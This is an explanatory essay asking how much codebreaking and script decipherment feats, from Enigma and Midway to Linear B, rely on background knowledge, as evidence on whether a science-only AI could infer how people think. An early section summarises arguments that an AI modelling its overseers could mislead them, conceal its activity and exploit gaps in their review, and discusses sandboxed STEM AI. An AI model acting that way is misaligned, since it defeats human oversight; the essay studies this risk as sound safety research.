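# How much feats of inference depend on background knowledge of the target's world

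## What is the claim, and what counts as background knowledge?

Codebreakers read secret messages, decipherers read ancient scripts that no living person had learned, geolocators work out where a photograph was taken, and privacy researchers identify people in records whose names have been removed. Each draws a large conclusion from a small amount of evidence. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite such feats to argue that a very capable reasoner could work out a great deal from very little.

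How far the feats support that argument depends on what the solver knew beforehand. Background knowledge means everything a solver knows before seeing the evidence in the case at hand, such as the language of the message, the sender's habits, or the look of road signs in a given country. The more of it solvers have, the less they need to get from the evidence. This matters in practice because some AI safety researchers want to build systems that learn about science and engineering but not about people.

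### A message from outside

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued for the power of reasoning in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Scientists treat each change as one bit. They notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with rows of 512 cells. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half.

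After years of analysis, two theories remain. Either the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule). Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automata. Physicists have to revise the laws of motion they had guessed when the third grid arrives, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

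So far the scientists have inferred only physics. Over millennia of further frames, they make out tentacled creatures that seem to be using signs to teach the word "rock". Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation and that the simulators are slow and not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures could have evolved, guess at their psychology, and plan how to persuade them to give humans access to their network. The plan succeeds. From the first conversation to the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

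The aliens stand for us and the humans for an AI that thinks much faster than we do. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he places that limit far beyond anything in the story. Other writers dispute his further claim that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

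A story cannot show that such inferences would succeed, because its author decides that they do. But Yudkowsky also relies on real precedents, such as cryptographers solving shorter messages that someone had deliberately obscured. That precedent needs checking, because the cryptographers may have known a lot about whoever obscured them.

The thinkers in the story also start with background knowledge. They know no facts about the aliens, but they belong to a social species, have a science of how minds evolve, and can recognise a language lesson. Yudkowsky follows the physics half of their inference grid by grid, giving reasons for each step, but covers the psychology half in a few sentences.

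### The opposing claim, and why AI designers should care

The opposing claim is that real feats of this kind succeed because the solver already knows the target's world, as the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued of cryptologists. A wartime codebreaker knows the enemy's language, ranks and routines before the first intercept arrives. He then uses the intercept only to choose among possibilities he could have listed in advance. Proponents of this view accept that intelligence helps, but dispute what it can do without that knowledge.

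The answer bears on a proposal in *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) for more work on AI systems that don't use human models. A human model is an AI's internal representation of how people think, behave or judge, such as a component that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. Much AI safety research relies on such models.

Kumar and Garrabrant begin with auditing. Suppose engineers ask an AI to design a mass transit system, test the design on invented city data and review the results. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI has no model of human judgement, but an AI with such a model may have found a design that suits the engineers judging it rather than the passengers. They compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that as the score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows about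 the subject.

Another concern is that a programmer could get the sign of an objective wrong, making the system pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted. The damage may be tolerable if the system is built around abstract puzzles, but a system whose objective encodes human values would pursue what people most want to avoid. An AI with an accurate account of human values also gives outsiders something to threaten.

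A good psychological model of its overseers would also make it easier for an AI to break into secured systems, conceal its activity or mislead them, because it could predict their mistakes and the loopholes they would miss. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative worries: a detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and a system that models people might develop agent-like parts with their own aims. They think modeling people increases the second risk only slightly.

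They concede a lot in return:

- It is hard to put such a system to good use. An AI that proves theorems or assembles materials atom by atom does not obviously lead to a future that people would want.
- Tasks carry traces of the people who set them. A transit system is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle holds some information about its designer.
- Written objectives usually leave out things that people care about, and nobody has a clear way to automate the step from a vague request to a correct specification without modelling the person who made it.
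- For some tasks the best method may be to copy parts of human thinking, which could bring information about human preferences along with it.

They do not regard their case as decisive. One practical suggestion is to favour training in virtual worlds over training on human text and video, because an AI trained that way is much less likely to develop human models. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a related design called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it was not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. Such a system is a domain-restricted AI, meaning one trained only on selected subjects, here with material about people left out.

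The manipulation argument depends on the assumption that an AI without a model of humans could not easily acquire one. If Yudkowsky is right about how much a reasoner can infer from very little data, leaving out material about humans adds little safety. Codebreaking and similar feats seem to support him, but if they depend on knowledge of people, they are weak evidence about an AI that has none. Even then, the restriction could fail, because the AI might rebuild the missing knowledge from physics, a few observations or the data it still receives.

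### Prior, evidence and bits

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes' theorem describes how evidence changes it. Alan Turing called it the factor principle in a wartime paper that editors typeset and released in 2015, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*. In terms of odds:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

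One bit of evidence for a hypothesis is an observation twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each bit doubles the odds. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so a hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 needs about 10 bits to reach even odds and about 7 more to pass 99% probability. A reasoner whose background knowledge justified starting at 1 to 30 would need only 5 bits to reach even odds.

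The same arithmetic works at any scale. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies it to a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations. About 27 bits of evidence give an even chance of having identified the winning combination, and 34 bits cut the chance of error below 1%.

Background knowledge sets the starting odds and also determines how much an observation changes them. Turing shows this with the Vigenère cipher, in which a key letter fixes how far each letter of the message moves along the alphabet. To test a guess at the key, he decodes a letter and checks how common the result is in English. In his count of 1,000 letters, E occurs 116 times and Q twice. By his formula, a letter that decodes to E multiplies the odds on the guess by about 3.3, and one that decodes to Q divides them by about 20. An analyst who supposed that all 26 letters were equally common would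 multiply by 1 every time. The same message would give him no evidence about the key until he discovered, perhaps from the intercepted messages themselves, that some letters are more common than others.

According to a University of Edinburgh tutorial, two people with different priors should agree on the strength of the evidence if they agree on what they would expect to observe under each hypothesis. People with different background knowledge often disagree about what to expect.

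Experience can also supply the prior. Turing imagines three messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and asks whether some rule of the cipher requires it. He puts the prior at about 1 in 5,000,000. The most speculative part of that figure is his guess of a 1 in 500 chance that a cipher would fix two neighbouring letters at all. Three matching messages then raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. Had he guessed 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 500, the same messages would have left the odds a little below even. He defends such guesses by saying that a cryptographer's experience "forms a kind of statistics". He also warns that the calculation leaves out other theories, for instance that VG stands for a common English pair such as TH. Someone who knew no English would have no reason to consider that theory.

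Yudkowsky's account of the limit in *That Alien Message* has the same dependence. A bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds that the reasoner considers probable. His ideal reasoner avoids this difficulty by using Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. The prior requires no knowledge of people, but the method would take infinite computing power to run. A real reasoner has to get a workable list of hypotheses from somewhere, and large amounts of raw data will not help him much if he cannot say what to expect under each hypothesis.

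### Four kinds of background knowledge

To compare cases as different as a cipher and a photograph, it helps to sort what the solver knew into four kinds:

- Physical knowledge: mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy.
- General knowledge of people: facts true of most humans, such as that they speak, repeat themselves and take shortcuts.
- Knowledge of the setting: facts about one language, culture or institution, such as German military phrasing.
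- Records on the target: stored data on the particular person, place or message.

How widely a fact holds determines which kind of knowledge it is. It is general knowledge of people that they use some letters more than others, at least wherever they write with an alphabet. It is knowledge of the setting that E is the most common letter in English. A file of one sender's earlier messages is a record on the target. A domain-restricted AI would have physical knowledge and, if the restriction worked, very little of the other kinds.

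An episode from 1942 illustrates this sorting. US Navy codebreakers could read parts of messages in the Japanese fleet code, and these pointed to an attack on a place the Japanese called AF. According to Jacobsen's *Navy Cryptology and the Battle of Midway* (2013), AF began to appear in decrypts on 4 March, and analysts at Corregidor in the Philippines identified it as Midway on 13 March. The Pacific stations relied on the Japanese system of designators, in which pairs beginning with A stood for American places. A Japanese plane reporting the weather near Midway that month had also mentioned AF, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com. People in Washington still argued for Johnston Island, Samoa, the West Coast or Hawaii.

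In mid-May Joseph Rochefort, who commanded the Hawaii station, asked his colleagues how they could settle whether AF meant Midway. The historian Frederick Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, prints the recollections of Donald Showers, then an ensign at the next desk. Jasper Holmes knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, and knew that an undersea cable still linked the island to Oahu. He suggested sending the island's commander instructions by cable to report by radio, in plain language, that its freshwater equipment had broken down. Joe Finnegan expected the Japanese on Wake Island to overhear this and inform Tokyo. On 22 May the Melbourne station published a decrypt in which Japanese naval intelligence reported that AF had water for only two weeks. The decrypt is a record from the time, but Parker searched the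 Pacific Fleet's files and found no order for the ruse, so the details of the meeting rest on memory.

| Kind of knowledge | What the codebreakers knew |
|---|---|
| Physical knowledge | A radio signal from Midway could reach Wake |
| General knowledge of people | Listeners pass on urgent news and tend to believe a call for help that they overhear |
| Knowledge of the setting | Designators beginning with A stood for American places; Wake would report to Tokyo |
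| Records on the target | The March decrypts; Midway's water supply and cable |

A doubter who thought the five candidate places equally likely would have given Midway prior odds of 1 to 4, and 2 bits of evidence would have raised those odds to even. The decrypt provided far more evidence than that, because Tokyo would have had almost no reason to report a water shortage at AF if AF had been Samoa. Rochefort's staff could arrange such strong evidence because they could predict what the Japanese would do with the message, whereas physical knowledge alone would have let them predict only that the signal would carry.

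The table lists what was present, but not how much each item contributed. The quarrel with Washington is weak evidence on that question. Jacobsen says analysts there also connected AF with Midway from the decrypts, but took it for a communications designator rather than a geographical one. They had similar records but read the setting differently, and they missed what their colleagues in the Pacific had seen. However, Jacobsen also describes a feud between Washington's war planners and its codebreakers that may have clouded judgement on both sides.

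## What did codebreakers know before they began?

At Midway the codebreakers had to settle the meaning of two letters in a code they could already partly read. Breaking into a system for the first time is harder. A well-documented case is Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encipher radio messages. Polish mathematicians worked out its internal wiring around the end of 1932 without having seen a military model.

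### How Enigma worked

Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 lamps in place of type. Pressing a key sent current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through a fixed entry drum into three rotors. Each rotor had 26 contacts on each side, with irregular wiring between them. A reflecting drum at the far end sent the current back through the rotors by another path, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor turned one step with each key press, so the same letter usually came out differently the next time.

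Because of the reflecting drum, the machine swapped letters in pairs at any given setting. If typing T lit Z, then typing Z lit T, so a recipient with the same setting could type in the ciphertext and read the message. The drum also prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself.

Operators took each day's rotor order, plugboard connections and starting positions from a printed table. Gaj and Orłowski (2003), in *Facts and Myths of Enigma*, put the number of possible daily keys at about 3.6 × 10²². For each message, the operator also chose three letters, called the message key, as the rotors' starting position. Until September 1938 he typed these three letters twice, using the day's common setting, and sent the resulting six letters at the head of the message. The repetition was meant to guard against poor radio reception.

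### Recovering the wiring

In the autumn of 1932, the Polish Cipher Bureau gave the problem to Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician. As Rejewski recalled in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, he had dozens of intercepted messages a day and a commercial Enigma, which had no plugboard and different rotor wiring from the military model. He also knew that the first six letters of each message were three letters enciphered twice.

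Call the machine's letter swaps at the six successive positions A, B, C, D, E and F. Suppose a message begins dmq vbn. Some unknown letter became d under A and v under D. Since A works in both directions, it turns d back into the unknown letter, and D then turns that letter into v. So A followed by D takes d to v, whatever the unknown letter is. Another message from the same day, beginning von puy, shows that the combination takes v to p. With 60 to 80 messages Rejewski could fill in the whole combination, which he wrote AD, and likewise BE and CF. On one day AD came out as:

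(dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

Each bracket is a cycle, in which every letter leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. Rejewski proved that the cycles must come in pairs of equal length, and that any two letters swapped by A lie in different cycles of the same length. So in this example, the only possible partner for a is s. But in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980), he says the theorem still left thousands or tens of thousands of possible solutions for the full set.

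Rejewski chose among the candidates by guessing what operators would type. An operator who had to pick three letters many times a day might well pick aaa. If someone had done so that day, the enciphered key had to begin with s and obey the pairing rule in its other positions. Three messages began with s, and only syx scw fitted. When Rejewski read it as aaa, many other keys turned into bbb, ccc and so on, which would hardly have happened if the guess had been wrong. He says the habit was only a hypothesis at first. Later the Germans banned triple letters, and operators began to avoid even doubled ones, a bias that was enough to recover the keys again.

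Now he knew A to F and could write down what the machine had done to produce them:

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

Here S is the plugboard, H the wiring between the plugboard and the entry drum, N the right-hand rotor, and Q the combined effect of everything beyond that rotor. P moves each letter one place along the alphabet and represents the rotor's step. The sign ⁻¹ means the operation is reversed. For B every P becomes P², and so on up to P⁶ for F. This gives six equations with four unknowns, and according to Gaj and Orłowski nobody knows whether they can be solved in that form.

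French intelligence supplied one of the unknowns, the plugboard connections S. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher department, had been selling documents to Captain Gustave Bertrand. In December 1932 Bertrand's office gave the Poles the daily keys for September and October, which included these connections.

Rejewski had to guess how the keys of the military Enigma were connected to its entry drum. In the commercial machine they were connected in keyboard order, beginning QWERTZU, and he assumed that the military machine was the same. He lost so much time on this that his superiors considered dropping the work. He wrote that buying the commercial machine had "greatly impeded the task". He then tried alphabetical order, and the first test succeeded.

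With S and H known, he could move them to the known side of each equation and adjust for the rotor's step. Call the results U, V, W and so on. Multiplying neighbouring equations and eliminating Q gave:

VW = T⁻¹ (UV) T, where T = N P N⁻¹

An equation of this form has dozens of solutions for T. The next pair of equations has the same T, so he looked for the solution common to both lists. From T he derived 26 versions of the rotor wiring N, which differed only in how far one face of the rotor was turned. The Germans had changed the rotor order between September and October, so he could recover two rotors this way. A German instruction manual helped him with the rest, because it printed a real message together with its encipherment. Later editions used an invented example.

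Rejewski called intelligence material, such as the stolen papers, the decisive factor, but he also saw a way to do without it. He could have waited for two days with the same rotor setting but different plugboard connections, and he expected one such pair in several hundred days. Gaj and Orłowski report another method from his unpublished manuscript, which needed a single daily key, about a year of intercepts and no guess about H. More evidence and labour could therefore have replaced much of the missing knowledge, at least on paper, though Rejewski doubted that the director would have waited.

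Not everyone who had Schmidt's documents found them useful. French cryptologists judged the first batch worthless in 1931, and the British filed their copies. The Poles had trained mathematics students who were fluent in German, and Rejewski thought the mathematics mattered more than the German.

The British experience shows how much one wrong assumption could hinder codebreakers. Dillwyn Knox had broken the simpler Enigma of the Italian navy in 1937. According to *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, he knew by 1938 that the German rotors had new wiring, but did not know the order of connections at the entry drum. He asked the Poles about this first when they met secretly near Warsaw in July 1939. Rejewski, citing a book by Knox's niece, says Knox was furious to learn that the order was simply alphabetical. His colleague Peter Twinn later recalled that this had seemed too obvious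 to be worth trying. The team did not lack talent, since Welchman (1986), in *The Birth of Ultra*, says that Alan Turing had also been working on Enigma with them before the meeting. However, the entry drum may not have been the only obstacle, because Knox apparently did not know that operators enciphered the message key twice.

### Cribs and the bombe

Codebreakers who knew the wiring still had to find the daily settings. The Polish methods relied on how operators sent message keys, but the Germans changed that procedure in 1938 and stopped repeating the key in May 1940. The British then relied mainly on cribs, which are stretches of plaintext that a codebreaker guesses are in a message. The Poles had already used a short crib, ANX, because most German messages began with "an", the German word for "to", followed by X for a space.

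The first step was to find where a crib might fit. Take an invented ciphertext, QETJWRTNA, and the crib WETTER, German for "weather". There are four possible positions:

| Letters of ciphertext against WETTER | Result |
|---|---|
| QETJWR | Impossible: E would stand for E |
| ETJWRT | Possible |
| TJWRTN | Possible |
| JWRTNA | Impossible: T would stand for T |

If the ciphertext letters behave like random ones, a wrongly placed crib of n letters avoids a clash with probability (25/26)ⁿ, which is about 46% for 20 letters and 14% for 50. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the placement is right, about 1.1 bits for the shorter crib and 2.8 for the longer. In a 200-letter message, a 20-letter crib would pass at about 82 wrong positions, so it helped a great deal to know that a phrase usually came at the start or the end.

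The second step was to find a machine setting that could produce the match. In the second row of the table, W becomes E at the first letter, E becomes T at the second, and T becomes W at the fourth, which forms a loop. Nobody knows which letter the plugboard swaps with W, but suppose it is K. If that guess and the rotor setting are both right, a current that enters the rotors at K and passes through them at those three positions comes back to K. If it comes back at another letter, K is the wrong partner for that setting. If all 26 possible partners fail, the rotor setting is wrong.

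The British bombe, an electromechanical machine that Turing designed, ran this test at every rotor position. It did not have to search the plugboard connections, of which Gaj and Orłowski count about 0.5 × 10¹⁵. That left 17,576 rotor positions for each of 60 rotor orders, or about a million in all. Testing one order took about 15 minutes, so all 60 took 15 hours. A wrong setting could pass a single loop by luck, so the British preferred cribs that gave several loops. The plugboard also swapped letters in pairs, and Gordon Welchman added a circuit, the diagonal board, that used this to find more contradictions.

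The bombe could keep working when the message-key procedure changed, but it needed a crib, which was a correct guess at some of the words in a message. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had a Crib Room where staff made these guesses from senders' full titles, standard greetings, weather forecasts and reports that there was nothing to report. Sometimes a German station sent the same message on two networks with different keys, so reading one version gave the British a long crib for the other. The Royal Air Force could also create cribs by laying mines at chosen positions so that German stations would send warnings naming those positions.

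Codebreakers could also use the rule that no letter becomes itself to catch a lazy operator. *The Enigma* describes how Mavis Lever, a British codebreaker, noticed that several Italian messages contained no L at all. A random text of 200 letters lacks a given letter only about once in 2,500 cases. Lever realised that these were test messages in which the operator had pressed nothing but L. Her discovery helped the British work out the wiring of new rotors.

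### Buying an answer with a test

The false report of a water shortage at Midway also provoked a message. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, could not commit his limited forces on a hunch, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA). His staff obtained the piece of knowledge they lacked with only a cable and a radio call.

The Melbourne analysts who published the Japanese report do not seem to have known about the ruse or been told to expect a water shortage. In their note, which Parker reproduces, they said they had asked Hawaii to check whether Midway's message was authentic, and that if it was, it would confirm the identification.

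Such a test can choose only among answers that someone has already thought of. It also requires a way to act on the target, which a person studying an ancient inscription or a murderer's old letter doesn't have.

### The Navajo code

The US Marines' Navajo code shows what happened when codebreakers did not know the setting. In 1942 the Marines recruited 29 Navajo speakers to build a spoken code for use in the Pacific. Some military terms had their own code words. The Navajo words for "iron fish" meant a submarine, and the word for "hummingbird" meant a fighter plane. To spell anything else, the speaker used Navajo words whose English translations began with the right letters, so the word for "ant" meant A.

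After the war, Japan's chief of intelligence, Seizo Arisue, said that Japanese codebreakers had broken the codes of the US Army and its air force but never the Marines' Navajo code. Joe Kieyoomia, an American soldier they had captured in the Philippines, spoke Navajo but had no training in the code. When his captors tortured him to make him translate, he could recognise only separate words that made no sense together.

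Without knowing Navajo, the Japanese could hardly tell where one word ended and the next began. Kieyoomia knew the language but not the code's vocabulary, which was information specific to the target. The code may still have been breakable. Battlefield messages lost their value quickly, but a team with accurate transcripts and more time could have counted how often each word recurred. The Marines evidently saw that danger, because they later added alternative words for common letters.

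### The Zodiac killer's second cipher

Alternative symbols for common letters also protected the ciphers of a murderer who called himself Zodiac. He killed at least five people in northern California in the late 1960s and wrote to newspapers about the killings. Donald and Bettye Harden, a couple who were amateur codebreakers, solved his first cipher, of 408 symbols, within about a week in August 1969. He posted the second, of 340 symbols, that November, and it went unsolved for 51 years. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke, 2024), written by the three people who solved it, describes their work and the earlier failures.

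The early codebreakers knew a good deal about Zodiac. By December 1969 the FBI had tried the key to the first cipher, several reading directions, and words that Zodiac had used before, including his misspelling "Christmass". A printout attributed to the NSA shows ANOTHERSLAVE being tried at one position after another. The guess was close, because Zodiac does boast about slaves in the message. But he had rearranged the letters as well as replacing them, so a correct phrase would not have appeared in a straight line.

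In 2015 Jarl Van Eycke and a forum user called daikon independently found the clue to the rearrangement by counting repeated pairs of symbols a fixed distance apart. Pairs of neighbouring symbols gave 25 repeats, while pairs 19 places apart gave 37. Random shuffles of the cipher averaged 20. The cipher's grid is 17 symbols wide, so the symbol 19 places later is one row down and two columns to the right. This was structural inference, which means finding regularities in data without knowing what the data are about. The solvers did not need to know English or anything about the killer.

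Sam Blake, an Australian mathematician, generated billions of possible rearrangements and kept those with many repeated pairs. On 2 December 2020 he and David Oranchak began running 655,088 variants through AZdecrypt, a program by Van Eycke that tries keys and scores the results by how well their letter sequences match those of English. By the next day one variant had produced HOPE YOU ARE, TRYING TO CATCH ME and THE GAS CHAMBER. The readable phrases made up 23% of the text, and the rest looked like gibberish.

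Stray readable phrases were common in such runs, but these three phrases caught the solvers' attention because they sounded like Zodiac, who had written in another letter that the police would never catch him. The variant divided the cipher into sections, and Oranchak ran AZdecrypt on the first nine rows alone. It failed because 63 different symbols in only 153 characters left too many possible keys. He then fixed the three phrases in place as cribs. They supplied 27 of the 63 symbols and 54% of the section's text, and the program quickly filled in most of the rest.

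Oranchak and colleagues later found that the program could solve the same nine rows without cribs if it used statistics on sequences of seven or more letters. More detailed knowledge of English could therefore replace the cribs, although the statistics still came from texts that people had written.

Knowledge of the case then helped to confirm the result. On 22 October 1969 a man claiming to be Zodiac had phoned a live television programme and said he did not want to go to the gas chamber. Zodiac posted the cipher 17 days later. In it he denies being the man "on the TV show" and says he is not afraid of the gas chamber. The denial is the better evidence, because Oranchak had given AZdecrypt the words about the gas chamber as a crib, but not those about the television show. The message also misspells "paradise" as "paradice", as the first cipher did.

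The other rows were still partly garbled. Zodiac had skipped a symbol on one line and written some words backwards at the end. Van Eycke had proposed nearly the right rearrangement in May 2020, but the program had returned nothing readable because of Zodiac's errors. Once the solvers allowed for the errors, the whole message made sense, and the FBI confirmed the solution on 11 December.

Knowing the case could also mislead people. Robert Graysmith, a cartoonist at one of the newspapers, published a supposed solution in 1986 that mentioned slaves, pills and a detective's name. This text suited the case, but he had reordered the letters so freely that FBI analysts thought he could have made almost any words fit. The 2020 solution allowed far less freedom because it used one regular rearrangement with a few corrections, and the cipher was long enough that a second sensible reading was very unlikely.

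### Sorting the cases

The Navajo row of the table lists what an eavesdropper would have needed, and the other rows list what the solvers had. The Midway ruse has already been sorted the same way.

| Case | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma wiring | Theory of permutations; electric circuits | People choose easy keys | Message keys sent twice; design of the commercial machine | Two months of daily keys; the manual's example |
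| Daily Enigma settings | No letter becomes itself | People repeat set phrases | German; military titles and report forms | Rotor wiring; messages resent on other networks |
| Navajo code | Statistics | Speakers repeat common words | Navajo and English | The code's vocabulary |
| Zodiac 340 | Statistics; systematic search | Writers make copying mistakes | Letter sequences of English | Zodiac's letters and first cipher; the television call |

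These solutions depended on mathematics as well as background knowledge. In 1969 the FBI knew English and had Zodiac's letters, but it had neither the count of pairs at distance 19 nor a computer that could test hundreds of thousands of rearrangements. Rejewski likewise used permutations to exploit evidence that others had ignored. But he needed a guess about lazy operators to choose among thousands of solutions, and AZdecrypt needed information about English to distinguish a message from gibberish. The British later worked out the structure of another German machine, the Lorenz teleprinter cipher, without having seen one, but they too knew the language of the messages.

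## What did the decipherers of ancient scripts know, and what happens where that knowledge is missing?

The wartime codebreakers usually knew what language the enemy wrote, but someone facing an ancient inscription may know neither the language nor the sounds of the signs. Scholars have still learned to read several lost scripts. In four famous cases they started from something they already knew, such as a list of kings or a related language. Other scripts remain unread because scholars lack such a starting point, although some survive in large quantities.

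To read a lost script, a decipherer has to find the sound of each sign and also work out what the words mean. An English speaker, for example, can more or less read a page of Finnish aloud without understanding it.

### Old Persian

In 1802 Georg Friedrich Grotefend, a 27-year-old schoolteacher in Göttingen, presented the first successful readings of the wedge-shaped cuneiform inscriptions at Persepolis in Persia. He used a great deal of prior knowledge to read them, although according to a story in the German National Library's *Georg Friedrich Grotefend*, he had bet a friend that he could work out an unfamiliar script without any aids or prior knowledge of what the text said.

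Before Grotefend, other scholars had found the slanting wedge that separates the words, and one had suggested that a frequent word of seven signs meant "king". Oluf Tychsen, who discovered the divider, attributed the inscriptions to the wrong dynasty and got no further. Grotefend assumed that they came from the Achaemenids, the dynasty of Darius and Xerxes. As Encyclopaedia Iranica's *GROTEFEND, GEORG FRIEDRICH* explains, he also followed the pattern of inscriptions by the Sasanian kings, who ruled Persia more than 500 years later. Antoine Silvestre de Sacy had recently read those inscriptions, which typically gave a king's name, then "great king, king of kings", then his father's name.

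Two of the Persepolis inscriptions fitted this formula. In one, a king named his father but did not call him a king. In the other, a second king named the first as his father and called him a king. Grotefend therefore needed a man who was not a king but whose son and grandson both were. Greek histories of Persia offered two possibilities, the families of Cyrus and Darius. Cyrus's father and son were both called Cambyses, but the inscriptions had different words for the grandfather and the grandson, which left Hystaspes, Darius and Xerxes.

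By matching the signs to the sounds of these names, Grotefend found approximate values for about ten signs, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, or 13, according to the German National Library. Most scholars ignored the result until 1823, when Jean-François Champollion read Xerxes' name in Egyptian on a vase that also had it in cuneiform.

Grotefend did much worse with the meaning because he did not know the relevant languages. He misread one inscription's statement that the god Ormuzd created the earth as a reference to a holy constellation. In 1836 Eugène Burnouf produced a far better translation of nearly the same text. Burnouf had correct values for only 16 of the 33 signs, about three more than Grotefend, but he knew more than anyone else at the time about Avestan, the language of the Zoroastrian scriptures and a close relative of Old Persian.

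Christian Lassen, who published in the same year, had 23 correct values. He remembered Herodotus's report that Darius had listed his subject nations on a column, so he searched the inscriptions for a similar list. He found one and correctly identified 19 of its 24 names. But he also expected the script to show the same vowels as Avestan, which led him to misread several sign combinations.

### Egyptian

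Knowing the right language was not enough to read Egyptian hieroglyphs. In the 17th century Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit scholar in Rome, studied Coptic, the late form of Egyptian that survived in the Egyptian church. He correctly argued that it descended from the language of the pharaohs. But he believed late Greek writers who had described hieroglyphs as symbols for sacred ideas, so he translated the name of the pharaoh Apries as a sentence about obtaining the benefits of the Nile through ceremonies to Osiris.

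The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in 1799, let later scholars check such ideas. It carries one decree in hieroglyphs, in an everyday Egyptian script and in Greek. Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphs in the surviving part, against 486 words of Greek, so each hieroglyph could hardly stand for a whole word.

Scholars already suspected that the oval frames in hieroglyphic texts enclosed royal names. The Greek text on the Rosetta Stone mentions Ptolemy, and a Greek inscription on an obelisk from Philae mentions Cleopatra, so they expected to find those names in the frames on the two monuments. The two names share the sounds p, o and l, and the same signs appeared where those sounds should be. Greek names might have been a special case, because Egyptian scribes had no other way to write them. So Champollion also needed to show that the Egyptians had spelled their own kings' names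 by sound.

One such name began with a picture of the sun and ended with two signs for s. National Geographic's *Hieroglyphics were a mystery until this man solved the riddle* explains that the Coptic word for the sun is "ra", and that the sign in the middle stood for "mes", meaning "gave birth to". Champollion read the name as Ramses, a king he knew of from ancient writers. Without Coptic, he would not have known what sound the picture of the sun stood for.

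In the popular version, Champollion's breakthrough came in a flash on 14 September 1822. *Champollions Entzifferung. Ist 1822 das Epochenjahr?*, a study of how he reached his results, casts serious doubt on that story. It also argues that the Rosetta Stone mattered much more to earlier, at best partly successful attempts than to his final results. The royal names gave him a starting point, but his book of 1824 still contained guesses and errors, and its results were not enough to translate a single Egyptian text accurately.

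### Ugaritic

Archaeologists found the first Ugaritic tablets at Ras Shamra in Syria in 1929, and scholars could read them by 1932. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) begins its account of the decipherment with Charles Virolleaud, who noticed that the words used only 30 different signs and concluded that the script was an alphabet. The place of discovery suggested that the language was Semitic and related to Hebrew and Aramaic.

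Hans Bauer, a German cryptographer who knew the Semitic languages, compared the beginnings and endings of words with Hebrew prefixes and suffixes. Snyder and colleagues illustrate this method with an invented language much like English, written in numerals. An analyst finds the words 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two both start with 152, so 34 and 5 might be the English endings -ed and -s. Then 3 would be e, 4 would be d and 5 would be s, and the third word would read "des" followed by an unknown letter. "Desk" fits, so 2 is k, and 152 must be "ask". The method works only because the analyst knows how English verbs end and that "desk" is a word.

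In this way Bauer identified his first two letters, and then words such as the one for "king". He still could not read the texts until he guessed that a word carved on an axe meant "axe". The guess was right, but he gave the word the wrong sounds, which Édouard Dhorme later corrected. Snyder and colleagues call the guess a stroke of luck, but it also relied on knowing that people write labels on things.

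### Linear B

The decipherers of Linear B did not know which language the script recorded, so their work is the best test of how far a reasoner can get without that knowledge. The British archaeologist Arthur Evans began finding the clay tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900. Small strokes separate the words, and many tablets are lists with numbers beside little pictures of people, animals or goods. Apart from the pictures, there are about 90 signs, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable.

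In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober looked for patterns without assuming a language or any sound values. She found sets of words that began alike but ended differently, which suggested that the language changed its word endings as Latin does. Latin can also show what such sets reveal. Suppose a script with one sign per syllable writes *lupo* and *lupi* (forms of the word for "wolf") and *domino* and *domini* ("master"). An analyst who replaces each sign with a number might see these four words:

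- 1-2 and 1-3
- 4-5-6 and 4-5-7

Signs 2 and 3 probably share a consonant, because the stem of the word ends in the middle of a syllable and only the vowel changes. The same goes for 6 and 7. If 1-2 and 4-5-6 play the same part in the lists, they probably have the same ending, so signs 2 and 6 share a vowel, as do 3 and 7. The analyst can arrange the signs in a grid without knowing how any of them sounded:

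| | First vowel | Second vowel |
|---|---|---|
| First consonant | 2 | 3 |
| Second consonant | 6 | 7 |

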